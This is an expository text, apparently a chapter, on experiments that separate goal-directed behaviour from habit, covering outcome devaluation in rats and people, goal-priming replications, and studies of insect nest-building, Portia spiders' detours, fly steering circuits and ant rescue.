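Suppose that a pellet counts as a reward of 1, the stored value of pressing is 0.8, and the learning rate is 0.1. If the agent presses and gets nothing, the value falls to 0.8 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.8) = 0.72. Each further unrewarded press reduces the current value by 10%, so it is 0.43 after six presses and 0.38, just under half its starting value, after seven.

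A model-based agent calculates the value of pressing when it has to choose, by multiplying the chance that pressing will bring a pellet by what a pellet is worth to it now. If the chance is 0.8 and a pellet is worth 1, the value is again 0.8, and the two agents may press equally often. If the pellet then becomes worthless, the value is 0.8 × 0 = 0, and the model-based agent does not press again.

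The model-free agent can't do this because it stores only how good pressing has been, as the number 0.8, and not what pressing produces. A new dislike of pellets therefore leaves the number unchanged. During the test, the number falls at the same rate as in an agent that still likes pellets, because neither agent receives any. This matches Adams's highly trained rats, which pressed equally whether or not they disliked the pellets.

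The equation also shows why a rewarded test would be misleading. If each press brought a disgusting pellet that counted as −1, the model-free agent's stored value would fall from 0.8 to 0.62, 0.46 and then 0.31 over three presses, and the agent would soon press much less than one that still liked pellets.

Incentive learning is consistent with a model-based agent, which needs a current estimate of a pellet's value. A rat may be able to update that estimate only by eating a pellet while in its new motivational state. Until then, it uses the old estimate and keeps pressing.

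Real brains may not keep the two kinds of control apart. Smith and Graybiel note evidence that the systems compete, that they merge, and even that the model-based system teaches the model-free one. In the last case, a rat that had come to dislike pellets might imagine pressing the lever and lower the stored value of pressing before the test began. It would then pass the test without representing the pellets as it held back, although it would have represented them earlier.

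### Habits that imitate planning

A model-free agent can also look like a planner if it responds to the right cues, as Akam, Costa and Dayan warned in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015). They studied the two-step task, a popular laboratory test of planning.

In an animal version of the task, a rat might choose between a left and a right lever. The left lever usually opens a red room and the right lever usually opens a blue one, but occasionally each opens the other room. One room is more likely than the other to contain food, and this changes from time to time. Suppose the rat presses the left lever, but the blue room opens and the rat finds food there. A simple model-free agent would press left again, because pressing left has just led to food, whereas a planner would press right, because the right lever usually opens the blue room. Researchers have therefore taken switching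 levers in this situation as a sign of planning.

But a rat that has done the task thousands of times could have learned to use the last trial's room and outcome as a cue. It would press right after food in the blue room or no food in the red one, and left after food in the red room or no food in the blue one. Rewards could teach it these four rules, since following them usually leads to food. It would then switch levers as a planner does, without representing which room each lever opens. Akam and colleagues showed with simulated agents that such strategies can be hard to distinguish from planning.

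Devaluation tests are less open to this explanation if the test puts the animal in a new situation. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed the lever while disliking what it produced, so no reward could have taught them to hold back when they did. Making food unwanted by letting the animal eat its fill is riskier. A rat that has often kept pressing at the end of a long session, when it was already full of pellets, could learn that pressing is hardly worthwhile when it is full, and fullness could then become a cue for stopping. Dickinson and Dawson's experiment avoids this problem because the rats had learned to press while hungry, and while thirsty they had consumed the foods but not pressed for them. They had no chance to learn a rule about pressing when thirsty, yet they pressed more in that state if the lever had produced the sugar solution.

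## Habits and unconscious goals in people

To test whether people form habits as Adams's rats did, researchers can have them press a button for snacks, make one snack less appealing and see whether they keep pressing for it. In the best-known experiment, extra practice made people more likely to keep pressing, as it had with rats. Larger studies have since failed to reproduce the effect, and psychologists disagree about whether people who keep pressing do so out of habit or because they still want the snack.

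### Pressing buttons for snacks

Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009), in *A specific role for posterior dorsolateral striatum in human habit learning*, asked 32 people to fast for at least six hours and then lie in a brain scanner. One abstract pattern on the screen meant that pressing a certain button would earn M&Ms, and another meant that a different button would earn corn chips. People could press as often as they liked, and a reward became available every ten seconds on average. One group had two eight-minute sessions on a single day, and the other had four sessions a day for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant and spent three more minutes with the buttons, which now delivered nothing.

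The one-day group pressed less for the snack they had just eaten, while the three-day group went on pressing for both. The difference was statistically reliable (p < .05), but Tricomi and colleagues analysed data from only 31 people, after excluding one outlier. As the three-day group practised, their posterior putamen also responded more strongly when a pattern appeared. This part of the human striatum seems to correspond to the dorsolateral region that rats need for habits.

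Nobody else had shown that practice makes people insensitive to devaluation. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) tried to show this in five experiments, the last two of which closely followed the original snack task.

| Task | People | Less and more training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | The experimenter disconnected one wrist |
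| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | The experimenter removed one earpiece |
| Pressing keys for pictures of coins | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | Some coins now cost points |
| Snack task in New York | 64 | About 1,900 or 8,600 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |
| Snack task in Amsterdam | 51 | About 2,100 or 11,400 presses | People ate their fill of one snack |

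In all five experiments, people responded less once the outcome had lost its value. For example, they cut their responses to the signal for a shock to the disconnected wrist by 74% on average, and to the other signal by only 2%. Extra training did not reliably weaken this adjustment in any experiment. The noise experiment came closest (p = .062), but people with 96 trials there adjusted at least as well as those with 48.

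Small samples probably don't explain the failure to find the original effect. If that effect was as large as it appeared, a sample of 16 people would have had an 80% chance of detecting it. Gera and colleagues later repeated the experiment in a scanner and also found no effect of training. This is evidence against a possibility de Wit and colleagues had considered, that the noise and stress of the scanner helped people form habits in the original study.

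The training may have been too short. In a diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people took 66 days on average to form a new everyday habit, with a range from 18 to 254. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* also attributes the difference between human and animal results to brief training over only a few sessions. But *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* cites evidence that several weeks of practice produce only slightly stronger habits than a few days. In an experiment described in that paper, contingency degradation, too, failed to reveal a habit after three days of training.

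All three researchers from the original experiment then joined a larger attempt to repeat it. Pool, Gera and colleagues (2022), in *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression*, ran five studies at four laboratories in Pasadena, Hamburg, Sydney and Tel Aviv. Extra training had no reliable effect in any of them. On average, people pressed less for the snack they had eaten, whether they had trained for one day or three.

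People differed widely in ways the averages did not show. Pool and colleagues sorted all 306 participants by how much their pressing had changed and found that 94 had clearly adjusted to the devaluation, while 212 had adjusted little or not at all. The proportions were similar in both training groups. The researchers suggested that most people had already formed a habit on the first day, so further practice could add little. In an exploratory analysis of 199 people, extra training did seem to produce habits in those with little anxiety and worry, while more anxious people seemed to have habits from the start.

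### When people still want the snack

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) argue in *The evaluation of devaluation* that the snack experiments are hard to interpret because someone who has just eaten a bowl of M&Ms may still want to take some home. Participants knew that nobody would force them to eat what they earned during the test. They might also have pressed to do well in the experiment or to relieve boredom. Some might have stopped eating before they were full, because they wanted to go home or feared looking greedy. In all these cases, pressing for the supposedly unwanted snack would be goal-directed.

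Vázquez-Millán and colleagues therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of diamonds and gold bars, each worth the same amount of money. They tested 123 students in Málaga and analysed the data from the 107 who had learned which pattern went with which picture. After one or three days of training, the students saw a message announcing a crisis in which one kind of treasure would reduce their earnings from then on.

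Extra training again made no reliable difference to how much people adjusted (p = .166). This time, though, 71 people adjusted strongly and only 36 were in the less sensitive group, most of whom also pressed less for the treasure that now cost them money. Strong adjustment was more common after three days of training (40 of 52 people) than after one (31 of 55), whereas it should have been less common if practice had produced habits. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues suspect that people with more practice were less confused by the new instructions.

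People who gave the devalued treasure better ratings, relative to the other one, also tended to adjust their pressing less (correlation 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalysed the snack data of Pool and of Gera and found that people whose liking for the eaten snack had fallen less also tended to adjust less (correlations 0.20 and 0.28). They also noticed that the method of sorting people could misclassify those who had pressed very little during training. In their own data, some of these people stopped pressing for the devalued treasure altogether, but the method classed them as insensitive because their pressing had hardly changed.

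These findings make it doubtful that the 212 people in Pool's study were acting out of habit, but don't show that everyone still wanted the snack. A correlation of 0.20 leaves most of the differences between people unexplained, though a single rating may be a poor measure of how much somebody wants a snack. Losing money also gives people a better reason to suppress a habit than being full does. Pressing for an unwanted M&M does almost no harm, so a person with a habit might not bother to resist it. Stronger devaluation should therefore reduce pressing whether it comes from a habit or a goal. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues accept that some people may have formed habits but overridden them, since the test gave people plenty of time to think.

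### Which conclusions are in doubt

The argument most directly challenges the claim that one day of button pressing gives most people a habit. Other researchers had already relied on that claim. Nebe and colleagues, for example, left the longer training out of their version of the task because they assumed a single day was enough.

Some findings about stress are also in doubt. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues did not find that anxious people were less sensitive to devaluation. In an influential earlier experiment, Schwabe and Wolf found that stress made people keep working for a food after they had eaten their fill of it. Buabang and colleagues later made the food taste unpleasant instead, and both stressed and unstressed people rejected it. Stress may thus make people less responsive to being full without making their behaviour habitual.

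Weak devaluation cannot easily explain the original finding of Tricomi and colleagues, because the snack became less pleasant to both groups by about the same amount. The failed replications are a better reason to doubt that finding. Weak devaluation is also less of a concern for the experiments in which rats became ill, since later sessions confirmed that the rats disliked the pellets.

Tests of a person's "habit propensity" are hard to interpret because people can fail them through strong habits, weak goal-directed control or simple confusion. In *General Habit Propensity Relates to the Sensation Seeking Subdomain of Impulsivity*, Dietrich, de Wit and Horstmann (2016) gave 105 people a test in which responding for certain animal pictures began to lose them points, a fairly clear devaluation. People who sought excitement found it harder to hold back, which they took as a sign of habit propensity.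 In de Wit's similar experiment with coins, six of the 43 participants seemed to have misunderstood the instructions. De Wit and colleagues think that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may fail these tests because their goal-directed control is impaired, even if their habits are no stronger than other people's.

Boredom can also act as a weak form of devaluation. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008), in *The Control of Instrumental Action Following Outcome Devaluation in Young Children*, taught children between one and four years old to touch pictures on a screen to see clips from different cartoons. They then repeatedly showed clips from one cartoon to make the children tire of it. When touching no longer produced any clips, children older than about two touched the picture for that cartoon less than the other picture, but the youngest children did not.

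This suggests that goal-directed control develops gradually, and *Goal-directed learning and obsessive–compulsive disorder* also states that it appears later in childhood than habit learning. But the youngest children may have wanted to see the familiar cartoon or enjoyed touching the screen for its own sake. Even if neither was true, the result concerns only one newly learned action, so a toddler who fails the test may still push a chair to the cupboard because she wants a biscuit.

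### Whether habits serve goals after all

Some psychologists doubt that habits are independent of goals. Kruglanski and Szumowska (2020), in *Habitual Behavior Is Goal-Driven*, argued that people persist in a routine because it still serves some goal or because they have not yet noticed that it no longer does. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* includes a more moderate version of this idea, in which a habit can be insensitive to its immediate result but still depend on a more distant one. For example, a man may not care how his usual beer tastes but still drink it because beer is part of a relaxing evening.

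The claim that a routine serves a goal is informative only if it specifies the goal in advance, because people can nearly always think of some goal the routine might serve. If the specified goal is relaxation, researchers could change whether drinking helps the man relax and see whether he still drinks.

Wood, Mazar and Neal argued, in reply to Kruglanski and Szumowska, that once a setting brings a practised action to mind, people carry it out unless they have the motivation and ability to do something else. An experiment with stale popcorn supports this. People with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room, although they could taste that it was stale in both places. When the researchers made people eat with the hand they didn't normally use, even those with strong habits ate less of the stale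 popcorn than of the fresh, which counts against the explanation that they ate it because popcorn is part of going to the cinema.

The best laboratory evidence for habits comes from tests that leave people little time to think. Hardwick and colleagues taught people which key to press for each of four symbols, in one session or over four days, and then swapped the correct keys for two of the symbols. People with more practice pressed the old key more often, but only when they had to respond quickly. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports a similar result in people who had to switch between two sets of learned responses. Those with extra training favoured the well-practised set when they responded after about half a second to a second, but this bias had largely disappeared when they responded after two and a half to three seconds.

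Misunderstanding can't easily explain these errors, because the same people responded correctly when they had more time, and they didn't want to press the wrong key. Practice must have linked the symbol to the movement strongly enough to compete with what they were trying to do. However, these tests changed which response was correct without changing what people wanted. In a test closer to devaluation, Luque and colleagues found that people responded more slowly when they had to abandon a practised response because its outcome had lost its value. The delay grew with training, but again only under time pressure.

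People may therefore form habits in the snack task and suppress them during a slow test. *Expected Value of Control* suggests that the importance of an outcome determines whether people suppress a response that a cue brings to mind. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which participants learned that a symbol went with a certain lemonade and, separately, that pressing a key earned that lemonade. Seeing the symbol then made them press the key more, though they had never pressed it with the symbol present.

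The experimenters next gave one lemonade a nasty taste. When participants had to drink their earnings straight after each part of the test, the symbol for that lemonade no longer made them press more. When they could take the drinks away in bottles, the symbol lost its effect at first but regained it in the second part of the test. This supports Vázquez-Millán's warning that an outcome may not be truly unwanted if people don't have to experience it soon.

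In a similar experiment with imaginary currencies, making a currency worthless weakened the effect of its symbol, but doubling a currency's value did not strengthen it. People who pressed the key in order to get money should have responded to both changes. The asymmetry makes more sense if the symbol prompted the response automatically and people intervened only when they had a reason to stop. The prompted response was still not a habit in the strict sense, because participants had never practised pressing the key when they saw the symbol. Explicit beliefs may also have played a part, since telling participants that a symbol marked the unrewarded action reversed its effect.

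### Goals that people do not notice

A cue can also activate a goal that someone has often pursued in the same setting, leading them to act on it without deliberating, as Bargh and Chartrand argued in *The Unbearable Automaticity of Being* (1999). For example, a man who always tries to impress people at parties may start doing so as soon as he walks into one. Unlike a habit of telling the same story, this goal lets him tell a joke to one guest and mention his job to another.

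Psychologists have tested for unconscious goals by priming, which means exposing people to words or pictures that may influence what they do next without their realising it. In *The Automated Will*, Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues (2001) gave some participants a word-search puzzle containing words such as "win" and "achieve". These participants found more words in later puzzles than people whose first puzzle had contained neutral words.

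But the words might have made people work harder by bringing energetic behaviour to mind, without giving them a goal. Bargh, Gollwitzer and colleagues reasoned that such an effect should soon fade, whereas a goal should stay active until the person achieves it. After a five-minute delay, the words had less influence on how participants judged another person, but more influence on participants' own performance.

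In another experiment, participants were making words out of letter tiles when a voice on an intercom told them to stop. A hidden camera showed that 57% of those who had seen the achievement words carried on, compared with 22% of the others. In a further experiment, the researchers interrupted the task and then let participants choose between finishing it and the more enjoyable task of rating cartoons. About two-thirds of the primed participants went back to the original task, compared with about a third of the others.

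Carrying on after the signal to stop is weak evidence of a goal, because habits can also make people persist. Returning to a dull task when a more enjoyable one is available is better evidence. But neither result shows that the goal itself was unconscious. The experimenters had asked everyone to find or make words, so participants knew what they were trying to do. The achievement words may only have made them want to do it more, and they may have been unaware only of the words' influence.

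The effect has also been hard to reproduce. In *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013) repeated the basic procedure on 98 people and tested a version with a five-minute delay on 66. The achievement words did not improve performance in either experiment.

Reviews of the whole literature look more favourable to priming. Weingarten, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *From Primed Concepts to Action*, combined 352 effects from 133 studies in which people saw words related to some behaviour. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, enough to put a typical primed participant ahead of roughly 63% of unprimed ones. Effects were larger when the words related to something participants valued. A goal would explain this better than a response tendency, because people have more reason to pursue what they value.

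Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Priming Behavior*, found a similar average of 0.37 standard deviations across 862 effects from 351 studies. Words that named a behaviour, such as "go", had about the same effect as words that did not, such as "church". But when the behaviour had less value to participants, only the words that named a behaviour had a smaller effect. This resembles the result of a devaluation test and suggests that some primes work through goals. The evidence is weaker than a devaluation test would provide, because it comes partly from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways.

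Both teams concluded that journals' preference for positive results had little effect on their averages. Close replications give reason to doubt this. Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, collected 70 close replications of many kinds of priming. Of the 18 that involved an author of the original study, 12 succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect in those 52 was almost exactly zero. The original authors may have been better at running the experiments, but an effect that only they can produce is a poor basis for a general theory. Statistical corrections for unpublished studies also can't fully remove the errors that arise when researchers try several analyses and report the one that works.

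The failures count less against Bargh and Chartrand's broader proposal, because a setting in which someone has pursued the same goal for years is a much stronger cue than a few words in a puzzle. Researchers could test the proposal by studying people who have long pursued a goal in a particular place, blocking their usual means of achieving it there, and seeing whether they find another without consciously deciding to pursue the goal.

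## Experiments on instinctive behaviour and navigation

Outcome devaluation suits actions that an animal has learned to perform for a reward. To study unlearned sequences, such as building a nest, researchers usually interfere with the work by taking away the object the animal is handling, undoing a step it has completed, or completing a step for it. An animal guided by a represented result should stop when the result is out of reach or already achieved, and should restore whatever is missing. An animal running through a routine should do whatever the next cue triggers, even if this no longer helps.

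### The goose and the missing egg

When a greylag goose sees an egg outside her nest, she stretches out her neck, hooks the underside of her beak over the egg and rolls it back. In 1938 Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported that if someone takes the egg away after she has begun, she keeps drawing her beak back to the nest as though the egg were still there.

An egg tends to roll off to one side, so the goose normally moves her beak from side to side to keep it on course. These corrections depend on the feel of the egg and stop when the egg is gone. Only the pull towards the nest runs to its end without feedback from the egg. Lorenz called such a movement a fixed action pattern, meaning an inborn, stereotyped sequence that a specific stimulus releases. Because all members of a species perform these patterns in the same way, he thought they were inherited. The stimulus need not be very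 specific, since Müller remarks in *The Foundations of Cognition* that geese treat a surprising variety of objects as eggs.

If the egg slips away, the goose settles on her nest, sees the egg outside and starts again. Seeing the egg again is enough to explain the new attempt, even though it looks like persistence.

The empty pull shows that the goose does not adjust this movement to its result. It is weaker evidence that she had no goal when she started, because a goalkeeper who dives for a ball also can't cancel the dive if a defender clears it first. The comparison is less convincing because the goose moves slowly enough that she could presumably stop. A better test would change what retrieving the egg achieves before she begins.

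### How often a wasp repeats herself

The digger wasp *Sphex* paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to her burrow. She leaves it at the entrance, goes inside, comes out and pulls it in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported in 1879 that he did this to one wasp forty times, always with the same result. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous as an example of mechanical behaviour that looks thoughtful.

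Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, found that they had taken it from an engineer, Dean Wooldridge, who told it in almost the same words in two books of the 1960s. One of Wooldridge's own sources went straight on to describe a wasp that stopped repeating, but he left her out. Fabre, too, had found a second colony where the wasps took the cricket straight in after a few attempts. Keijzer also collected the results of later researchers:

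| Researchers | Wasp | Result |
|---|---|---|
| George and Elizabeth Peckham, 1900 | One *Sphex ichneumonea* | Repeated at most seven times, then took the prey in |
| Gerard Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Repeated up to 20 times, then took the prey in |
| Walter Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Repeated at most three or four times |
| Jane Brockmann, 1985 | 31 *Sphex ichneumoneus* | 12 repeated all 15 times, 10 broke the loop, 5 gave up searching and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

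Wasps therefore don't usually repeat the routine endlessly. But their stopping doesn't show that a goal guides the behaviour, because repetition can also weaken a response. A wasp might then skip going inside and perform the next step.

The wasps that kept repeating the burrow visit may still have had a goal. Some wasps use the visit to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey and going in again was useful because prey can get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in backwards. If the visit is useful, a wasp that wanted the cricket safely inside might also repeat the visit every time.

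In a more informative observation from Keijzer's review, one of Teschner's wasps was nesting on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times while she was turning round. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the opening and braked it with her legs as she turned. An animal trying to get a caterpillar into a hole might well do this, but it is a single observation.

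Baerends and his wife studied wasps that look after several nests at once and visit each before bringing more food. They replaced a nest with a plaster one so they could change the number of caterpillars inside. The wasp adjusted her later deliveries to what she had found on her visit, and the effect could last into the next day. She must have kept some record of the nest's condition, but it was a record of the nest as she had found it, and it could serve as a stored cue for how much food to bring.

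### Damaged mud funnels

The biologist William Thorpe suggested that wasps and birds might build by comparing the growing nest with an inherited image of the finished one. If such an image guided the building, it would be a represented goal. *An Investigation of the Mechanisms Underlying Nest Construction in the Mud Wasp* (Smith, 1978) tested the idea on an Australian wasp of the genus *Paralastor*. The female builds a mud funnel over the entrance to her underground nest, and the inside of the funnel is so smooth that smaller, parasitic wasps fall out when they try to enter.

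The wasp builds the funnel in five stages:

1. She raises a stem about 3 cm high.
2. She bends it over until the opening is at about 20 degrees to the horizontal.
3. She spreads the rim into a flange about 2 cm across.
4. She widens the flange, mostly on the side nearest the stem.
5. She builds the edge downwards to form a bell.

Smith broke the almost finished funnels of 12 wasps back to earlier stages. All 12 rebuilt them, and one did so seven times. An animal with an image of the finished funnel would be expected to rebuild it, but rebuilding would also happen if the state of the funnel triggered each stage of building.

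To separate these explanations, Smith twice piled 15 mm of muddy soil around the base of the stems while four wasps were still building them. The wasps compensated, and their finished funnels were within 4 mm of their original height above the ground. He then raised the soil around the funnels of four wasps that had already begun to bend the stem. None of these wasps compensated. They kept building as usual, and the bell reached the ground before they could complete it.

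A wasp with a mental image of the finished funnel should have noticed the problem in both cases. She could have started again, since these wasps routinely demolish the funnel once the nest is full. Smith concluded that the height of the stem triggers the bending, after which the wasp no longer responds to height. The angle of the opening seems to trigger the building of the flange. When Smith tilted three funnels back after the wasps had finished bending them, they resumed bending until the angle was again about 20 degrees.

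In Smith's model, a wasp returning with mud checks for the feature that triggers the next stage. If it is missing, she checks for the feature that triggered the current stage and, if she finds it, continues that stage. If that is missing too, she searches for any of the five triggers and resumes at the matching stage. This would explain the rebuilding, and also why three of four wasps that had barely started a stem completed the nearly finished funnel that Smith put on top of it. The fourth couldn't get into her nest properly. Smith had not seen *Paralastor* make these inspections, though researchers had observed inspections in other wasps.

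Smith also made holes in the necks of four nearly complete funnels. The wasps could not reach the holes from the rim for long enough to repair them. After delays of up to 20 hours, each built a second funnel on top of the first, starting over the hole. Smith suggested that the hole acted as the same cue as the hole in the ground where a stem normally starts. He thought this clearly conflicted with the idea of an inherited image. The half-buried bells are better evidence against that idea, because a bell pressed into the soil has no obvious use, while a second funnel might still have kept parasites out of a hole that the wasp couldn't plug.

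The wasps seem to have something like a thermostat's setting. Smith twice broke off four funnels between 25 and 44 mm high, and each wasp rebuilt hers to within 4 mm of its original height. Something in the wasp must determine how high her stem gets before she bends it. But this setting applies to only one feature of one stage of building. Most of the experiments involved only three to five wasps, all from one small population, so other mud wasps might build differently.

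### Spiders that lose sight of their prey

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. A spider that could see its prey all the way might just take whichever path brought it closer. In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) therefore hid the prey during the journey. From the top of a wooden cylinder, a spider could see a dead spider hanging at the end of one of two raised paths, but it lost sight of the prey once it climbed down. In some arrangements, it then had to walk away from the prey or past the start of the wrong path.

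Tarsitano and Jackson tested 624 spiders, each in only one of 12 arrangements. Many chose neither path, but those that chose usually took the right one. This preference was statistically reliable in five of the six pairs of arrangements. The researchers looked for a simple rule that might explain which detours the spiders attempted, such as a preference for clockwise routes, but found none.

Spiders on the wrong path also gave up more often than those on the right path, even where neither group could see the prey. Almost half of the spiders on the wrong path gave up at the top of the first pole. Tarsitano and Jackson infer that the spiders could tell from there that they had gone wrong, but do not know how. However, the spiders chose their own paths, so those that chose the wrong one may have been less attentive or less interested from the start.

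In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) removed the prey once the spider had left its viewpoint. All 15 species they tested reliably preferred the path that led to where the prey had been. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) reports that 251 spiders took that path and 15 took the other.

In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson later tested whether the spiders make a detour only when they need one. The spiders started on a tower surrounded by water, which they avoid. A winding walkway always led to the prey, and sometimes a causeway led straight there. With the causeway in place, 49 of 60 spiders went directly towards the prey. Without it, 38 of 60 went to the walkway. None of the 49 spiders that saw pieces of leaf instead of prey took the walkway.

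The spiders may have had to remember only where the path began. *Portia* could have traced the path back from the prey with its eyes, then gone to the start. *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention* supports this, describing spiders that seemed intent on the start of the right path as they climbed down. Cross and Jackson also suspect that spiders simply follow the walkway once they reach it. Even so, the spiders chose a starting point because it was connected to the prey, and they went there without seeing the prey.

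Other experiments suggest that *Portia* remembers the prey as well as the path. In one described by Cross and colleagues, a spider faced a lure for 30 seconds, then a shutter hid the lure for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose, fewer spiders attacked if the lure had been replaced with a different kind of prey, but turning the original lure to face another way made no detectable difference. In another experiment, spiders were less willing to finish a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to one, while the prey were out of sight.

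This is good evidence that *Portia* represents prey it cannot see. A memory of what is behind a shutter is by itself more like a belief than a goal, but the detours show that the spider also uses such information to choose a path towards prey it has not yet reached. *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* notes that *Portia* hunts patchily distributed prey that behave in diverse ways, and Schulz would expect goals to be useful in such conditions. However, the experiments do not rule out that the sight of prey triggers an inborn procedure for tracing and following paths.

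### A direction in the fly's brain

Researchers used the behaviour of the wasps and spiders to infer what these animals represent. In fruit flies, researchers have recorded a possible goal signal in the brain and changed it to see where the fly goes.

A walking fly can keep a steady angle to a distant landmark for hundreds of body lengths, and the angle it picks seems arbitrary. In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tethered flies on a floating ball, facing a screen on which a bright bar moved around them as they turned, much as the sun would seem to. The researchers recorded two groups of cells, EPG and FC2, in a central region of the brain. In each group, activity is concentrated in a patch that can move. The position of the EPG patch indicates the fly's heading, and the researchers suspected that the position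 of the FC2 patch indicates which way the fly is trying to go.

These directions are the same while a fly keeps to its course. To separate them, the researchers suddenly moved the bar 90 degrees and held it there for two seconds, as if something had spun the fly round. On average, the EPG patch moved by about 90 degrees while the FC2 patch stayed in place. The researchers analysed only trials in which the fly then turned back to its old course, because in the others it might have changed its goal.

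They next used a laser to activate FC2 cells at two places, which should have represented directions about 180 degrees apart. The flies tended to settle on one heading for each place, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies, whose FC2 cells did not respond to the laser, did not switch headings in this way. The flies stopped turning when they reached the new heading and walked on, so the laser was not simply triggering a turn to the left or right. Flies that had been standing still were slower or less likely to respond.

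Another group, the PFL3 cells, receives both the heading and goal signals and connects to cells that control steering. Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command*, modelled how these cells could compare heading and goal. The PFL3 cells that turn the fly right and those that turn it left each receive a copy of the heading, shifted by 67.5 degrees in opposite directions. Each group is more active the closer its shifted copy is to the goal.

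Suppose the goal is due north and the fly faces 30 degrees west of it. The copy in the right-turning cells then points 37.5 degrees east of north, and the copy in the left-turning cells points 97.5 degrees west. North is closer to the first of these, so the right-turning cells are more active and the fly turns right, towards its goal. The strength of the turn is roughly:

turning command = maximum × sin(angle between heading and goal)

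The turning command is half its maximum at 30 degrees from the goal and reaches its maximum at 90 degrees, but it is zero at 180, so a fly facing directly away from its goal would get no command to turn. Real flies turn quickly in that position, and Westeinde and colleagues attribute this to another group of cells, PFL2, which are most active when the fly faces away from its goal. When the researchers activated these cells, flies generally turned, though often in an unpredictable direction, and those that had been walking forwards stepped backwards. PFL2 cells thus seem to make the fly turn faster without determining which way it ends up facing.

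Westeinde and colleagues inferred each fly's goal from the direction in which it had been walking, and they call the cells that supply the goal "putative". Recording and stimulating FC2 cells therefore provides better evidence that the brain represents a goal direction. But *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* reports that one steering neuron receives goal signals as well as signals about smells and temperature, so a turn alone doesn't reveal whether a cue or a represented direction caused it.

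### Directions and wanted outcomes

The FC2 signal stands for a direction that the fly may not yet be facing, and it helps select the turn towards it. The signal is a represented goal in this minimal sense, though a thermostat's dial setting plays a similar role. The fly would represent more than a direction if it also represented an outcome it valued, such as food it expected to find there. The flies in these experiments were not walking towards anything in particular, so their behaviour doesn't show that they represented such an outcome.

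An observer could take Dennett's intentional stance towards all the animals in this section, but the other criteria separate them:

| Behaviour | Persistence and plasticity | What the animal seems to represent | Belief and desire criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goose rolling an egg | Met in part: she steers the egg and tries again, but completes the pull without it | Nothing absent, as far as the test shows | Not shown |
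| Digger wasp storing prey | Met in part: some wasps change their behaviour and others keep repeating it | The condition of a nest she has inspected | Not shown |
| Mud wasp building a funnel | Met for most damage, but not when the soil rises late | At most, settings for single stages | Not shown; the half-buried bells count against a goal of completing the funnel |
| *Portia* making a detour | Met: it reaches prey by different routes | Unseen prey, and probably where the path starts | Not shown, though its choices depend on prey being present |
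| Fly keeping a course | Met: it returns to its course after a disturbance | A direction | Not shown |

Researchers could test a fly's belief by reversing the display, so that turning right had the visual effect of turning left. If the circuit works as Westeinde and colleagues propose, a fly slightly off course would keep turning further from its goal, much as Hershberger's chicks chased their food away. A fly that learned to turn the other way would be adjusting its action to the result.

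Researchers could test for desire by teaching a fly that food lies in a certain direction, making the fly stop wanting that food while it is somewhere else, and checking whether the FC2 signal changes before the fly meets the food again. A similar test might work for *Portia*. The spider could view two kinds of prey at the ends of two paths, eat its fill of one kind, and then choose a path while neither prey is visible. Cross and colleagues report that *Portia* can remember the number of prey for up to 21 minutes, which might be long enough for it to eat a small meal before choosing.

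## Rescue and helping in ants, rats and mice

An animal that frees another may have the goal of ending the other's trouble. It may instead be following a routine triggered by a smell or a cry, or it may want something for itself, such as company or an end to the noise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have mostly trapped one animal and watched what its companions do.

### Ants that bite the snare

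The ant *Cataglyphis cursor* lives in sandy ground in southern France, where collapsing sand sometimes buries workers. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives* (2009), Nowbahari, Scohier and colleagues imitated this in the laboratory. They looped a nylon thread round an ant's waist, tied it to a disc of filter paper and hid the paper under sand, leaving the ant's head and thorax free. Five ants from one colony then spent seven minutes with the trapped ant.

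The researchers ran nine tests with each of six things in the sand: an active nestmate, a nestmate chilled until it stopped moving, an ant from another colony, an ant of another species, a cricket larva and an empty snare. At least one ant tried to free the active nestmate in all nine of its tests, but no ant attempted a rescue in the other 45. The ants threatened or attacked the foreign ants and the cricket larva, and ignored the chilled nestmate and the empty snare.

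The rescuing ants dug, carried sand away, pulled the victim's legs and bit the thread holding it. They never pulled its antennae, which are easily injured. Nowbahari and colleagues argue that a chemical call for help could directly trigger digging and pulling, but that it is hard to see how it could guide an ant's bites to the thread.

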